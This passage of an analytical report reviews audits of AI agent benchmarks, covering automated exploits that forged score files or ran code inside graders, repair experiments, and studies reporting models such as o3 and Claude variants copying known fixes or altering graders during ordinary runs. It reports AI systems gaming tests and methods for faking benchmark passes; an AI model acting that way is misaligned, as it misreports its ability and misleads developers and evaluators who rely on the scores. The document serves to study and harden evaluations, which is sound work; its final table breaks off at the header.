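In a second pass, a checker reads the exploit and compares it with the team's rules on what a model could see and do. This is the weakest part of the method because the checker is also a language model reading code. It let through the WebArena exploit, in which the stand-in answered the judge's calls itself. A successful run is therefore strong evidence that the harness awarded the points, but weaker evidence that a real agent could have got them the same way.

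### Results on ten benchmarks

The May audit covered five benchmarks from the April report and five new ones:

| Benchmark | Tasks passed by the exploit | Hack rate | Main flaws, according to Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 100% | Trust in alterable output |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 100% | No isolation, trust in alterable output |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 100% | No isolation |
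| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 100% | Reachable answers, weak matching |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 100% | Trust in alterable output |
| FrontierSWE (new) | 17 of 17 | 100% | No isolation, trust in alterable output |
| NetArena (new) | 5,000 of 5,030 | 99.4% | Agent text executed by the grader |
| MLE-bench (new) | 74 of 75 | 98.7% | Reachable answers, gaps in scoring logic |
| SkillsBench (new) | 79 of 88 | 89.8% | No isolation |
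| AgentBench (new) | 300 of 903 | 33.2% | Agent text executed by the grader |

FrontierSWE, from Proximal Labs, consists of 17 programming tasks that can take an agent up to 20 hours each. The grader runs after the agent in the same environment, and the harness reads the final score from a file that the agent can write. The exploit forged this file and got full marks on every task.

NetArena tests network management in three applications. In the largest, the agent answers each question with a short program. The grader runs that program inside its own process, so the agent's code can change how the grader judges answers. The exploit passed all 5,000 questions in this application. The remaining 30 tasks presumably belong to the other two applications. Wang and colleagues describe similar faults in those two but report no passes.

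SkillsBench has 88 tasks that test how well agents use packaged instructions, called skills. The agent has administrator rights in the container where the grader later runs. The exploit passed 79 tasks and failed on the other nine only because of errors loading their containers.

AgentBench combines five kinds of task. In the database tasks, the grader can run part of the agent's answer as code, so a single answer can change the grader to pass every later database task too. The exploit passed all 300 database tasks but none of the 603 tasks of other kinds.

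On MLE-bench, the exploit submitted labels recovered from a public download. Wang and colleagues report a perfect score on the same metric for all 74 successes. That can't be literally right, because the competitions use different metrics. But correct labels should score well on almost any metric, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the number of successes.

The download is a bigger problem. The instructions for the version of BenchJack used in the audit ban downloading files, but the ban appears in a paragraph about benchmarks without a working scaffold, and MLE-bench supports existing scaffolds. On a narrow reading, the instructions therefore allowed the exploit. But a second version of the tool, which people can load into their own coding agents, lists the ban as a general rule, and this seems to be what the team intended. Wang and colleagues also mention a way to win a gold medal on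 MLE-bench using only what is already in the container. They don't report how many competitions it would win, so we can't replace the 74 with a figure from an exploit that clearly follows the rules.

### How accurate is "nine of ten"?

Wang and colleagues write that their exploits were nearly perfect on nine of the ten benchmarks and that only AgentBench fell below 90%. SkillsBench also fell slightly below, at 79 of 88 (89.8%), but this hardly matters because the exploit's failures there were purely technical.

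The contrast between NetArena and AgentBench is more misleading. On both, the exploit got full marks on one part of the benchmark, and Wang and colleagues report no passes on the rest. The hack rates differ (99.4% and 33.2%) mainly because the vulnerable part contains almost all of NetArena's tasks but only a third of AgentBench's. If NetArena gave its three applications equal weight, the same exploit would score 33%. The hack rate is the right measure of how far a cheating agent could raise the published score, but it doesn't measure how much of the benchmark's code is sound.

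### Shared machines and generous permissions

A lack of isolation or misplaced trust in output is a main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks. Wang and colleagues consider these the most important classes of flaw because an agent can exploit them without reasoning about individual tasks. For example, it can replace the program that reports the results without knowing anything about databases or image formats.

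Influenceable judges are not among the main flaws because few of the ten benchmarks rely on judges. Excessive permissions are not among them either, although they affect every benchmark except WebArena. Wang and colleagues list seven benchmarks whose containers lack common restrictions, such as limits on network access or administrator rights, and also mention administrator rights on SkillsBench and FrontierSWE.

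Hao Wang told R&D World that people need to think much more carefully about "pipeline design". He said traditional software projects had a stage for designing the whole system, which many agent benchmarks skip. This explanation fits FieldWorkArena, where the code never called its function for checking answers. It fits Terminal-Bench less well, because its developers had thought about the design and had a good reason to run the tests in the agent's container, but evidently assumed that agents wouldn't try to cheat.

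### 219 flaws of very unequal reach

BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws in the ten benchmarks, about 22 per benchmark. Most fall into four classes: answers the agent can reach, graders that execute the agent's text, gaps in scoring logic, and reliance on output the agent can alter. Graders that execute the agent's text account for the most severe flaws, while weak matching and judges the agent can influence are among the least severe.

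The total of 219 flaws is less certain than the hack rates. It appears to come from BenchJack's search stage, whose instructions describe each finding as detected but not yet verified. The exploits confirm only the flaws they use, and BenchJack is instructed to keep each exploit simple and not to demonstrate several methods. Many of the 219 are therefore plausible but undemonstrated. The total also depends on whether a fault repeated in ten tasks counts as one flaw or ten.

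Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in the benchmark. To see why this matters more than the number of flaws, let N be the number of tasks and Tᵢ the set of tasks that an agent can pass by using flaw i. An agent that uses all n flaws can reach a hack rate of

|T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ| / N

If a single flaw affects every task, the hack rate is 100% and the other flaws can't raise it. If each flaw affects only one task, the hack rate can't exceed n/N, where n is the number of flaws and N is the number of tasks.

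Terminal-Bench has flaws in individual tasks and a flaw that affects every task. Five of its 241 tasks have faults of their own, which would together allow a hack rate of 2%. The container shared by the agent and the grader allows a hack rate of 100% by itself, so repairing the five tasks would not lower the rate. Isolating the grader properly could bring it down to about 2%.

A flaw that affects every task takes less work to exploit than several flaws that each affect only some tasks. An agent can use the same method throughout without reading the instructions, instead of having to recognise each flaw separately.

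SWE-bench Verified shows the difference between local and general flaws on a larger scale. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) had language models write wrong patches for 49 of the benchmark's tasks, each designed to pass that task's tests. One such patch worked only for the file names that appeared in the test. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, wrong patches passed on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. These attacks had to be designed separately for each task and succeeded on only some of them, whereas the Berkeley team used a single settings file to pass all 500 tasks.

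Counting the tasks that contain a flaw can also understate how many tasks it affects. Only one OSWorld task runs a desktop setting as code, but an agent that exploits it can change the scores of all the remaining tasks. AgentBench's database grader has a similar problem, because a change made during one task lasts into the next. Auditors therefore need to record both where a flaw is and what an agent can change through it. Benchmark designers can limit this spread by starting a fresh grader for every task.

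### How other audits compare

Other researchers had audited agent benchmarks before the May paper. Zhu and colleagues introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in July 2025 and applied it by hand to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench, MLE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, introduced BenchGuard, which has language models compare the parts of each task. The three methods look for different things:

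| | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | BenchGuard | BenchJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the audit | People | Language models that read the task files | A coding agent that also runs the benchmark |
| What they look for | Any reason why a score might not reflect ability | Contradictions between the instruction, gold answer, grader and environment | Ways to pass without doing the task |
| Usual effect of the flaws on scores | Too high or too low | Mostly too low | Too high |
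| Main evidence | Experiments | Agreement with benchmark authors and experts | A working exploit |

Zhu and colleagues' checklist is based on task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader gives credit if and only if the agent has completed the task. A benchmark fails the first condition if an agent can copy a gold answer, and the second if an agent can forge a test log. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported their results.

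Some of these flaws were as severe as those in the Berkeley results. On SWE-Lancer, another software engineering benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving a task by overwriting the tests, even though they were in a password-protected archive. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing scored 38% and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Researchers therefore knew before April 2026 that an agent could get a perfect score without solving a task. The Berkeley team's contribution was to get similar results on many prominent benchmarks and then automate the search for flaws.

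The checklist also covers honest mistakes that are largely outside BenchJack's purpose. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a post about the same audit in the newsletter ddkang, describes a WebArena task about the duration of a route. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the benchmark accepted "45 + 8 minutes". Zhu and colleagues found the opposite error in OSWorld, where changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks and lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

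BenchGuard mostly finds tasks whose graders reject correct work. In one, the instructions asked for drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader looked for their ordinary names, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Tu and colleagues found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and its authors confirmed all of them. In a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, experts had already revised 17, correcting 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of those problems for less than $15, and the best single model found 13.

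The low cost doesn't include the human work of sorting the findings. The five models produced 383 findings on those 50 tasks, including many duplicates and minor warnings. BenchJack avoids some of this work because a successful exploit needs less interpretation. But it can't use an exploit to demonstrate the kind of defect BenchGuard finds, because nobody can raise a score by exploiting a task that rejects correct answers.

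This explains why a benchmark can do well in one audit and badly in another. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* applied a method similar to BenchGuard's to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. Coding benchmarks had one of the lowest rates, at 14.1%. Yet SWE-bench Verified, one of the coding benchmarks with the highest hack rates in the May audit, can have hundreds of clearly written tasks and still let an agent forge the results. A designer who wants trustworthy scores would need both kinds of audit.

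### Is every exploit really a failure to solve the task?

The claim that BenchJack solved nothing rests on the design of its exploits and a language model's reading of them. Rajan argues that auditors should check such claims by running code wherever they can. Rajan did this in the SWE-bench Verified experiment by comparing the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the gold answer. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to have cheated on 14 tasks, but on three of them it had only submitted the correct fix. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see any of the gold answer, 31% of its successful "exploits" matched the real fix. If a bug needs only a small change, fixing it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

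Rajan groups BenchJack with systems that rely on language models or people to confirm exploits. This is a little unfair, because BenchJack runs its exploits through the harness. But a run shows only that the harness gave credit. The May paper reports no comparison like Rajan's, which would be most useful on OSWorld, where creating the expected file or setting may be most of the task.

Rajan's results also show that a hack rate depends on the attacker, since the rate more than doubled when a stronger model was given the same tasks and tests. An audit that finds no exploit is therefore weak evidence of security, because the next model may find one. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that leading models could hack 16% of 1,968 command-line tasks under what it calls realistic constraints. That figure isn't directly comparable with BenchJack's 100% on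 Terminal-Bench, because the tasks and the limits on the attackers were different.

*TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for each passing attempt, based on the task's requirements, and discards any that the gold answer fails. It checked 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five coding benchmarks and found that 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement. Counting these as failures reduced the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Most of these models may have been trying to do the work, since an incomplete solution can pass weak tests by accident. A perfectly isolated grader would have accepted the same faulty solutions, because isolation protects the tests from tampering but doesn't make them more thorough.

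## Whether repairing the harness stops the exploits

Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the ten benchmarks in their May audit. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but on most benchmarks BenchJack soon found a new exploit that worked nearly as well.

### How the repair experiment worked

In the experiment, one AI agent, BenchJack, attacks the benchmark, and a second coding agent defends it. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Code for both. The defender reads the working exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws, then changes the harness to block them. The team reruns the old exploit on the repaired harness. BenchJack then audits it from the beginning and tries to build a new exploit.

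The old exploit's hack rate fell to nearly zero on almost every benchmark, so a maintainer who tested only that exploit would conclude that the repair had worked. The new exploit is a better test, because an attacker whose method stops working will look for another.

### Results after one round

The table compares the original hack rates with those of the new exploits.

| Benchmark | Hack rate before repair | Tasks passed by the new exploit | Hack rate after one round |
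|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 17 of 17 | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 98.7% | 74 of 75 | 98.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 228 of 241 | 94.6% |
| SkillsBench | 89.8% | 79 of 88 | 89.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| NetArena | 99.4% | 3,487 of 5,030 | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 171 of 731 | 23.4% |
| AgentBench | 33.2% | 135 of 903 | 15.0% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 29 of 369 | 7.9% |
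| WebArena | 100% | 52 of 812 | 6.4% |

The average hack rate across the ten benchmarks, weighted equally, fell from 92% to 58%. Six benchmarks stayed at 69% or higher, and the other four fell to 23% or lower.

AgentBench's hack rate fell by more than half, but the new exploit passed different tasks. The first exploit passed 300 tasks, all involving databases, and the second passed 135, all involving operating systems. The repair therefore seems to have protected the database tasks completely, while BenchJack found a weakness in the operating-system tasks. If that weakness was there from the start, at least 435 of the 903 tasks (48%) were hackable before the repair, and the original figure of 33% was too low.

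SkillsBench has the same hack rate in both columns, apparently for different reasons. In the first run, the exploit missed nine tasks because their containers failed to load. In the second, Wang and colleagues attribute all nine misses to repairs of individual tasks. If both explanations are right, the repairs protected a few tasks even though the hack rate didn't change.

The new exploit failed in only one MLE-bench competition, where a change to the medal rules blocked it. The repaired harness awards gold only for a score above the cutoff, and a perfect score in that competition equals the cutoff. Wang and colleagues count this as a successful repair, but an honest agent with perfect predictions would also miss the gold medal.

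The 17 out of 17 result on FrontierSWE is weaker evidence than it seems. The benchmark's real container images were unavailable, so the harness used stand-ins that lacked the files for most tasks. On several tasks, the grading script stopped before it reached the repair. Wang and colleagues report that the exploit also worked when the repair ran, because the agent and the grader still shared a container.

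### Keeping the grader's evidence out of the agent's reach

According to Wang and colleagues, the source of the grader's evidence was the best single predictor of whether a repair held. Repairs tended to hold if a separate container, process or user account produced the data the grader read. If the agent could reach whatever produced that data, new checks only made the exploit take more work.

On Terminal-Bench, for example, the defender made the harness delete any test files the agent had planted, reject empty results and take the verdict from a more controlled source than the text on the terminal. These changes were sensible, but the tests still ran in a container where the agent had administrator rights, so it could interfere with the new checks too.

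The results mostly fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues say FrontierSWE, NetArena, Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench lack the necessary separation, and all four stayed at 69% or higher. They say SWE-bench Pro, MLE-bench, OSWorld and AgentBench have at least some of it, and all but MLE-bench fell to 23% or lower.

MLE-bench is an exception because its answers can be found in public Kaggle data. The defender moved the benchmark's private copy of the answers and the final grading out of the agent's container, but the agent could still copy the labels from the public data.

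It is hard to treat this explanation as a rule that the experiment tested. Wang and colleagues arrived at it after seeing the results, and they list OSWorld and AgentBench both among the benchmarks with separation and among those without it. Both classifications are partly right. OSWorld's grader, for example, runs outside the virtual machine but reads files from inside it.

Some repairs worked without moving the grader. On OSWorld, AgentBench and WebArena, the defender changed the harness to read the agent's text as data instead of running it as code. This closed the flaw because the grader only needed a value, such as the name of a desktop setting. NetArena was harder to repair because its answers are programs that the grader has to run. The defender restricted what these programs could do but kept running them in the grader's process, and the new exploit still passed 3,487 tasks.

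### Why SWE-bench Pro did better than Verified

Exploits initially scored 100% on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. After one round of repairs, they scored 80% on Verified and 23% on Pro. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to Pro's stronger separation. Its repaired harness makes the folder with the grading files read-only, saves the test output in a separate folder and cuts off network access. It also rejects a run if the log lists a required test as a failure anywhere, even if the test is also listed as a pass.

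However, the two benchmarks also use different programming languages. All of Verified's tasks are in Python, compared with 266 of Pro's 731 public tasks. All 171 of the new exploit's successes were on those Python tasks.

| Set of tasks | Tasks | Passed by the new exploit | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all Python | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| SWE-bench Pro, Python | 266 | 171 | 64% |
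| SWE-bench Pro, other languages | 465 | 0 | 0% |

On Python tasks alone, the gap is 16 percentage points instead of 57, so most of the difference between the headline figures comes from the tasks in other languages. The repairs had some effect on those 465 tasks, because the original exploit passed all of them and the new one passed none. But the new exploit relied on features of the Python projects, so its failure on the other tasks may only mean that BenchJack did not find a new method for those languages in one round.

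The remaining 16 points are hard to attribute to any one change. For example, the defender moved the code that reads Pro's results out of the container, but Verified's had always run outside it. On both benchmarks, that code still depends on a log from a container that runs the agent's patch.

A fresh container would not fully solve this problem, because the tests have to run the agent's code, so the harness must bring that code into the new container. The harness could properly separate the agent's code from the tests by running the agent's program in one process and judging its output from another. But many software tests call a program's functions directly, so the designers would have to rewrite them.

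### Three rounds on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues then repeated the cycle of repair and attack on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The loop ends when BenchJack can't build a working exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign. After three rounds, the hack rate was below 10% on all four benchmarks and zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

The summary of the May paper describes this as a fall from near 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. That is true of three of them, but AgentBench started at 33%. A rate under 10% could also still include many hackable tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, there could be as many as 73, which would be 27% of the Python tasks if all of them were in Python.

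The four benchmarks were also the ones on which the first round of repairs had worked best. Wang and colleagues call them more securely designed, but identified them by their results after that round. The experiment shows that further rounds can help where the first has already helped a lot. It gives no evidence that three rounds would fix Terminal-Bench or FrontierSWE.

A hack rate of zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. The attacker and the defender used the same coding agent, so they may have overlooked the same weaknesses. A stronger model might still find an exploit, as Rajan's experiment on SWE-bench Verified suggests.

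### Repairs that reject honest work

To judge a repair, we also need to know how many correct solutions still pass, because a harness that failed every agent would have a hack rate of zero. Wang and colleagues do not report this, and some of their repairs would fail agents that solved the task. On OSWorld, the defender found tasks in which the expected answer came from the agent's virtual machine, and made the harness give every agent zero on them. On SWE-bench Verified, the repaired harness rejects any patch that changes certain project settings files, although a correct fix may need to change one.

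*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* describes a similar experiment that also checks whether the repaired grader accepts honest work. One agent, the hacker, looks for an exploit, and another, the fixer, changes the grader to block it. A third agent, the solver, then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the repair only if the solver passes. The hacker can read the grader's code, which helps it find weaknesses that a stronger model might find without the code. Fixers working on different tasks can share repairs.

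The researchers ran this loop with Gemini 3 Flash and then tested the repaired graders with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The KernelBench figures come from one task, but all 100 tasks in that part of the benchmark use the same grader.

| Share of attempts that passed | Before repair | After repair |
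|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks based on published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts | 76% | 65% |

The loop needed the researchers' help to produce the ideal-looking KernelBench results. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution. The fixers blocked a standard way of submitting code, which this solution didn't use, and the final grader rejected every honest attempt. The researchers then had the fixer relax two of the defences, which brought honest passes back to 98% without letting any attacks through.

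Relaxing the defences had worked less well earlier. After five rounds, the strict grader rejected every attack made without hints, but also every honest attempt. The relaxed version accepted 98% of honest attempts, but also 61% of the attacks. By the eighth round, the relaxed grader distinguished attacks from honest attempts.

The researchers used a real solver throughout on Terminal-Bench, and the repairs still made some honest attempts fail. They ran three attacks without hints and three honest attempts on each task, so the two rates are directly comparable. The repairs stopped about 52 of 231 attacks and caused about 25 of 231 honest attempts to fail, or roughly one honest success lost for every two attacks stopped. For a task that required the agent to debug a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which caught faked results but also rejected some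 legitimate changes to the model.

The repairs worked least well against the published exploits for Terminal-Bench, which came partly from the April report. These exploits interfere with the programs and environment that the tests depend on. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* also identifies a task that no change to the grader could fix. The agent has to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but an ordinary deletion looks the same from inside the container.

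### The Agent-Eval Checklist

Wang and colleagues recommend designing benchmarks securely from the start and offer designers the Agent-Eval Checklist, a list of 30 yes-or-no questions. They do not discuss what following these recommendations would require, but the audited benchmarks give a good idea of that.

| Category | Questions | Main principle | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Grade outside the agent's environment and keep the answers out of it | Tasks must deliver results that the harness can copy |
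| Input handling | 4 | Read the agent's output as data instead of running it | Answers that are programs need a separate, restricted environment |
| LLM judges | 5 | Keep the agent's text apart from the grading rules | Filters can damage honest answers |
| Answer matching and totals | 5 | Match short answers closely and count every task | Correct answers in an unexpected form may fail |
| Scoring logic | 3 | Make sure that every task reaches a real check | Small, since a few test runs reveal many faults |
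| Permissions | 5 | Give the agent only the access that the task requires | Designers must choose settings for each task |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | Attack the whole evaluation before release | Expert time or computing costs for every revision |

Isolation matters most, given the repair experiment's results. If the agent and the grader must share an environment, the checklist recommends using operating system permissions to control which files the agent can read and change. This protection is weaker and fails if the agent has administrator rights.

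If the harness leaves crashed tasks out of the total, an agent could raise its score by crashing the tasks it expects to fail. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and 20 others crash. Its score is 50% if the crashed tasks are counted and 62.5% if they are left out.

In adversarial testing, designers should check everything the scoring code reads and ask what would happen if the agent controlled it. This is a good way to find the fault in SWE-bench's test log, but limited testing can miss such faults. Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks went through limited adversarial testing before release, and the Berkeley exploit still worked on all of them.

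A benchmark could satisfy 29 of the checklist's 30 questions and still have a hack rate of 100% if its grader ran where the agent could control it, so the number of questions satisfied is not a security score. The checklist also doesn't cover whether a correct solution still passes, so designers who follow it should also run their gold answers and some varied honest solutions.

### Fixes that maintainers adopted

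Wang and colleagues describe their patches as "merged or proposed" but do not say which ones the benchmarks' maintainers accepted. The hack rates after repair therefore apply to the team's patched copies, and the public versions may be more or less secure.

The clearest change maintainers have made is to Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal-Bench. On 15 May 2026, three days after the May paper, Harbor's maintainers announced that tasks could use a separate container for grading. They presented it partly as a convenience, because designers can install the grader's software in advance and avoid failed downloads during a test, and partly as an additional security boundary. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench also run on Harbor, so their designers could use it too, but they have to turn it on.

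Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed some tasks, partly to make them more resistant to reward hacking, according to Harbor. Version 3.0 adopted separate grading. The files it copies to the grader include database snapshots and images of whole virtual machines, so tasks can still be quite complex.

Terminal-Bench now tests each new task with three kinds of agent during review. A leading model attempts the task normally, another agent runs the known solution, and a third tries to cheat. Wang and colleagues' repair experiment included only the cheating agent.

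Terminal-Bench's developers left internet access open, against the checklist's advice, because they wanted agents to have their full set of tools. They instruct agents not to look up solutions. They call this instruction "surprisingly effective", but an agent can still ignore it. They also say that two of the eight tasks they removed for version 4.0 had publicly available solutions.

The maintainers relied on rules for the older Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. A run that passes by reward hacking now scores zero, and the maintainers remove a submission if they find cheating. These rules can correct a published score, but they leave the harness unchanged.

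Other benchmarks have made narrower repairs. SWE-bench checks the exit status, *WebArena Verified* matches text more strictly, and Fujitsu has added a scoring script for FieldWorkArena. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 announcement gives no hack rate, so we don't know how well its separate grader would withstand the kind of attack that defeated the Berkeley team's own patches.

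## Whether models exploit harnesses in ordinary runs

Wang and colleagues say they did not test whether leading models use their exploits in normal evaluations. Other evidence shows that models sometimes cheat without being told to, usually by simpler methods than the Berkeley team's. The effect on scores ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points.

### From a hack rate to an inflated score

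A hack rate does not tell us how far cheating has raised a published score. To see why, let N be the number of tasks and H the set of tasks that some exploit can pass. Let U be the tasks that a particular agent passed by using an exploit, and C the tasks that the same agent would have passed without one. The agent's score is inflated only by the tasks in U that are not in C, so

inflation = |U \ C| / N ≤ |U| / N ≤ |H| / N

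The last of these quantities, the hack rate, is an upper limit on the inflation. A hack rate of 100% is uninformative because the inflation can't exceed 100% anyway.

The first two quantities differ because an agent may copy the answer to a task it could have solved by itself. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured both for Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. It saw the problem and Opus's actions but not whether the run had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the known fix. Cursor then removed the projects' history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again.

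| Quantity, for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Tasks the Berkeley exploit could pass | 100% |
| Tasks the agent passed after retrieving the fix | About 55% |
| Fall in the score with those routes closed | 14.1 points |

The agent's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the agent had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved. The agent could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without help, so the 63% overstates how much the score was inflated.

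In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from their revision of the benchmark. A leading model passed 351 tasks with fixes it had copied word for word from GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, it still passed 237 of them. The 114 it no longer passed are about a third of the tasks with copied fixes, or 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks.

Even the fall in score measures inflation only approximately, because restricting internet access also stops an agent from reading documentation, and its results vary from run to run.

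### Two early cases

In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were hacking its tests, for example by altering a grader while it ran. Wang and colleagues cite METR's report as finding reward hacking in more than 30% of evaluation runs, but the rate varied widely between tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate for o3 of 30.4% on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks.

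One possible reason is that the model could see how some RE-Bench tasks computed the score. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on some of these tasks. If this is the reason, the 30% rate reflects the tasks as much as the model.

In the second case, the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, publicly reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history of the projects it was tested on, which still contained the later fixes. Without the copying, it would have scored between about 61% and 81%, depending on how many of those bugs it could have fixed itself.

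SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their containers, according to Jain. Cursor had downloaded its copies before that change, so its agents could still find fixes in them. Anyone comparing SWE-bench scores therefore needs to know the containers' date as well as the benchmark's version.

### Copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has the same weakness because its public tasks come from open projects whose developers have already made the required changes. In Cursor's audit, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web in 57% of runs and found the fix in the project history in 9%.

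An agent can do this without setting out to cheat. In one task from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent had to fix a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. It tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and started looking for the solution. A programmer might sensibly do the same at work, but on a benchmark it means the score partly measures the ability to find an existing fix.

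*SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) is an article about a broader experiment by Zheng and colleagues. They ran seven models on the ordinary benchmark and again after removing four ways to find the answers. They deleted the project history, hid answer files, took identifying details out of the task descriptions and blocked code-hosting sites. The table combines two of their results with Cursor's.

| Model | Study | Ordinary score | Score with routes closed | Fall in points |
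|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | 78.80% | 57.32% | 21.48 |
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Jain | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | 49.98% | 49.11% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Jain | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |

On the ordinary benchmark, GLM-5.2 opened local answer files on 103 tasks and found answers online on 49. Dan and colleagues report that closing the routes to the answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. That is a net loss of 171 tasks, but GLM-5.2's two scores imply a loss of 157. The task counts may come from a different comparison than the scores, though the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

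The models at the bottom of the table had much the same opportunities as those at the top and lost almost nothing. We therefore can't correct published SWE-bench Pro scores by subtracting the same amount from each.

Copying can also change rankings. Among the 18 combinations of model and effort setting that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth in the ordinary harness and last in the strict one. By comparison, no agent moved more than three places after 28 faulty Terminal-Bench tasks were repaired. The Composer 2.5 result is more credible because Cursor makes the model, although the company also has an interest in promoting CursorBench, its own benchmark based on private code.

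### The same model on different benchmarks

Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. LLM judges read each run and decided whether the agent had earned its pass. They recorded a violation only if the run showed how the agent had bypassed the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that the bypass affected the grade or was meant to. The table shows the share of each model's passed tasks that had a violation, on two benchmarks that the Berkeley team had also exploited.

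| Model | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 of 49 (24%) | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 49 (73%) | 1 of 67 (1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 36 (11%) | 2 of 67 (3%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 (2%) | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | 10 of 78 (13%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 96 (0%) | 0 of 68 (0%) |

The Berkeley exploits scored 100% on both SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. Yet Claude Fable 5 committed violations on 73% of the tasks it passed on SWE-bench Pro and only 1% of those it passed on Terminal-Bench. The share of a benchmark's tasks that can be exploited is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will cheat. Whether a ready-made answer is available seems to matter more, since most of the violations on SWE-bench Pro involved finding the official fix in the project history.

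The table is not a fair comparison of models because Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not standardise which agents could access the internet or the project history. Claude Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each SWE-bench Pro task, while the other models had one, so it had more chances to commit a violation.

The low violation rates for the two newest models are encouraging but hard to explain. Claude Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Claude Fable 5, partly because an agent that stops copying will fail some of the tasks it used to pass. The drop in passes explains only a small part of the drop in the violation rate, because Claude Fable 5 had violations on 24 of the 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the low rates to better alignment, because the newer models may have had less access to the answers.

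### Planted answers on Terminal-Bench

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) gave every model the same opportunity to cheat by putting the gold answer and hidden tests in a folder inside the container for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Monitoring software recorded any access to these files, so nobody had to judge this from the transcript. Five models attempted every task under five sets of instructions, for 2,225 runs in total. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent opened or changed the planted files.

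| Model | No warning | Told to avoid hacking | Told to avoid an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
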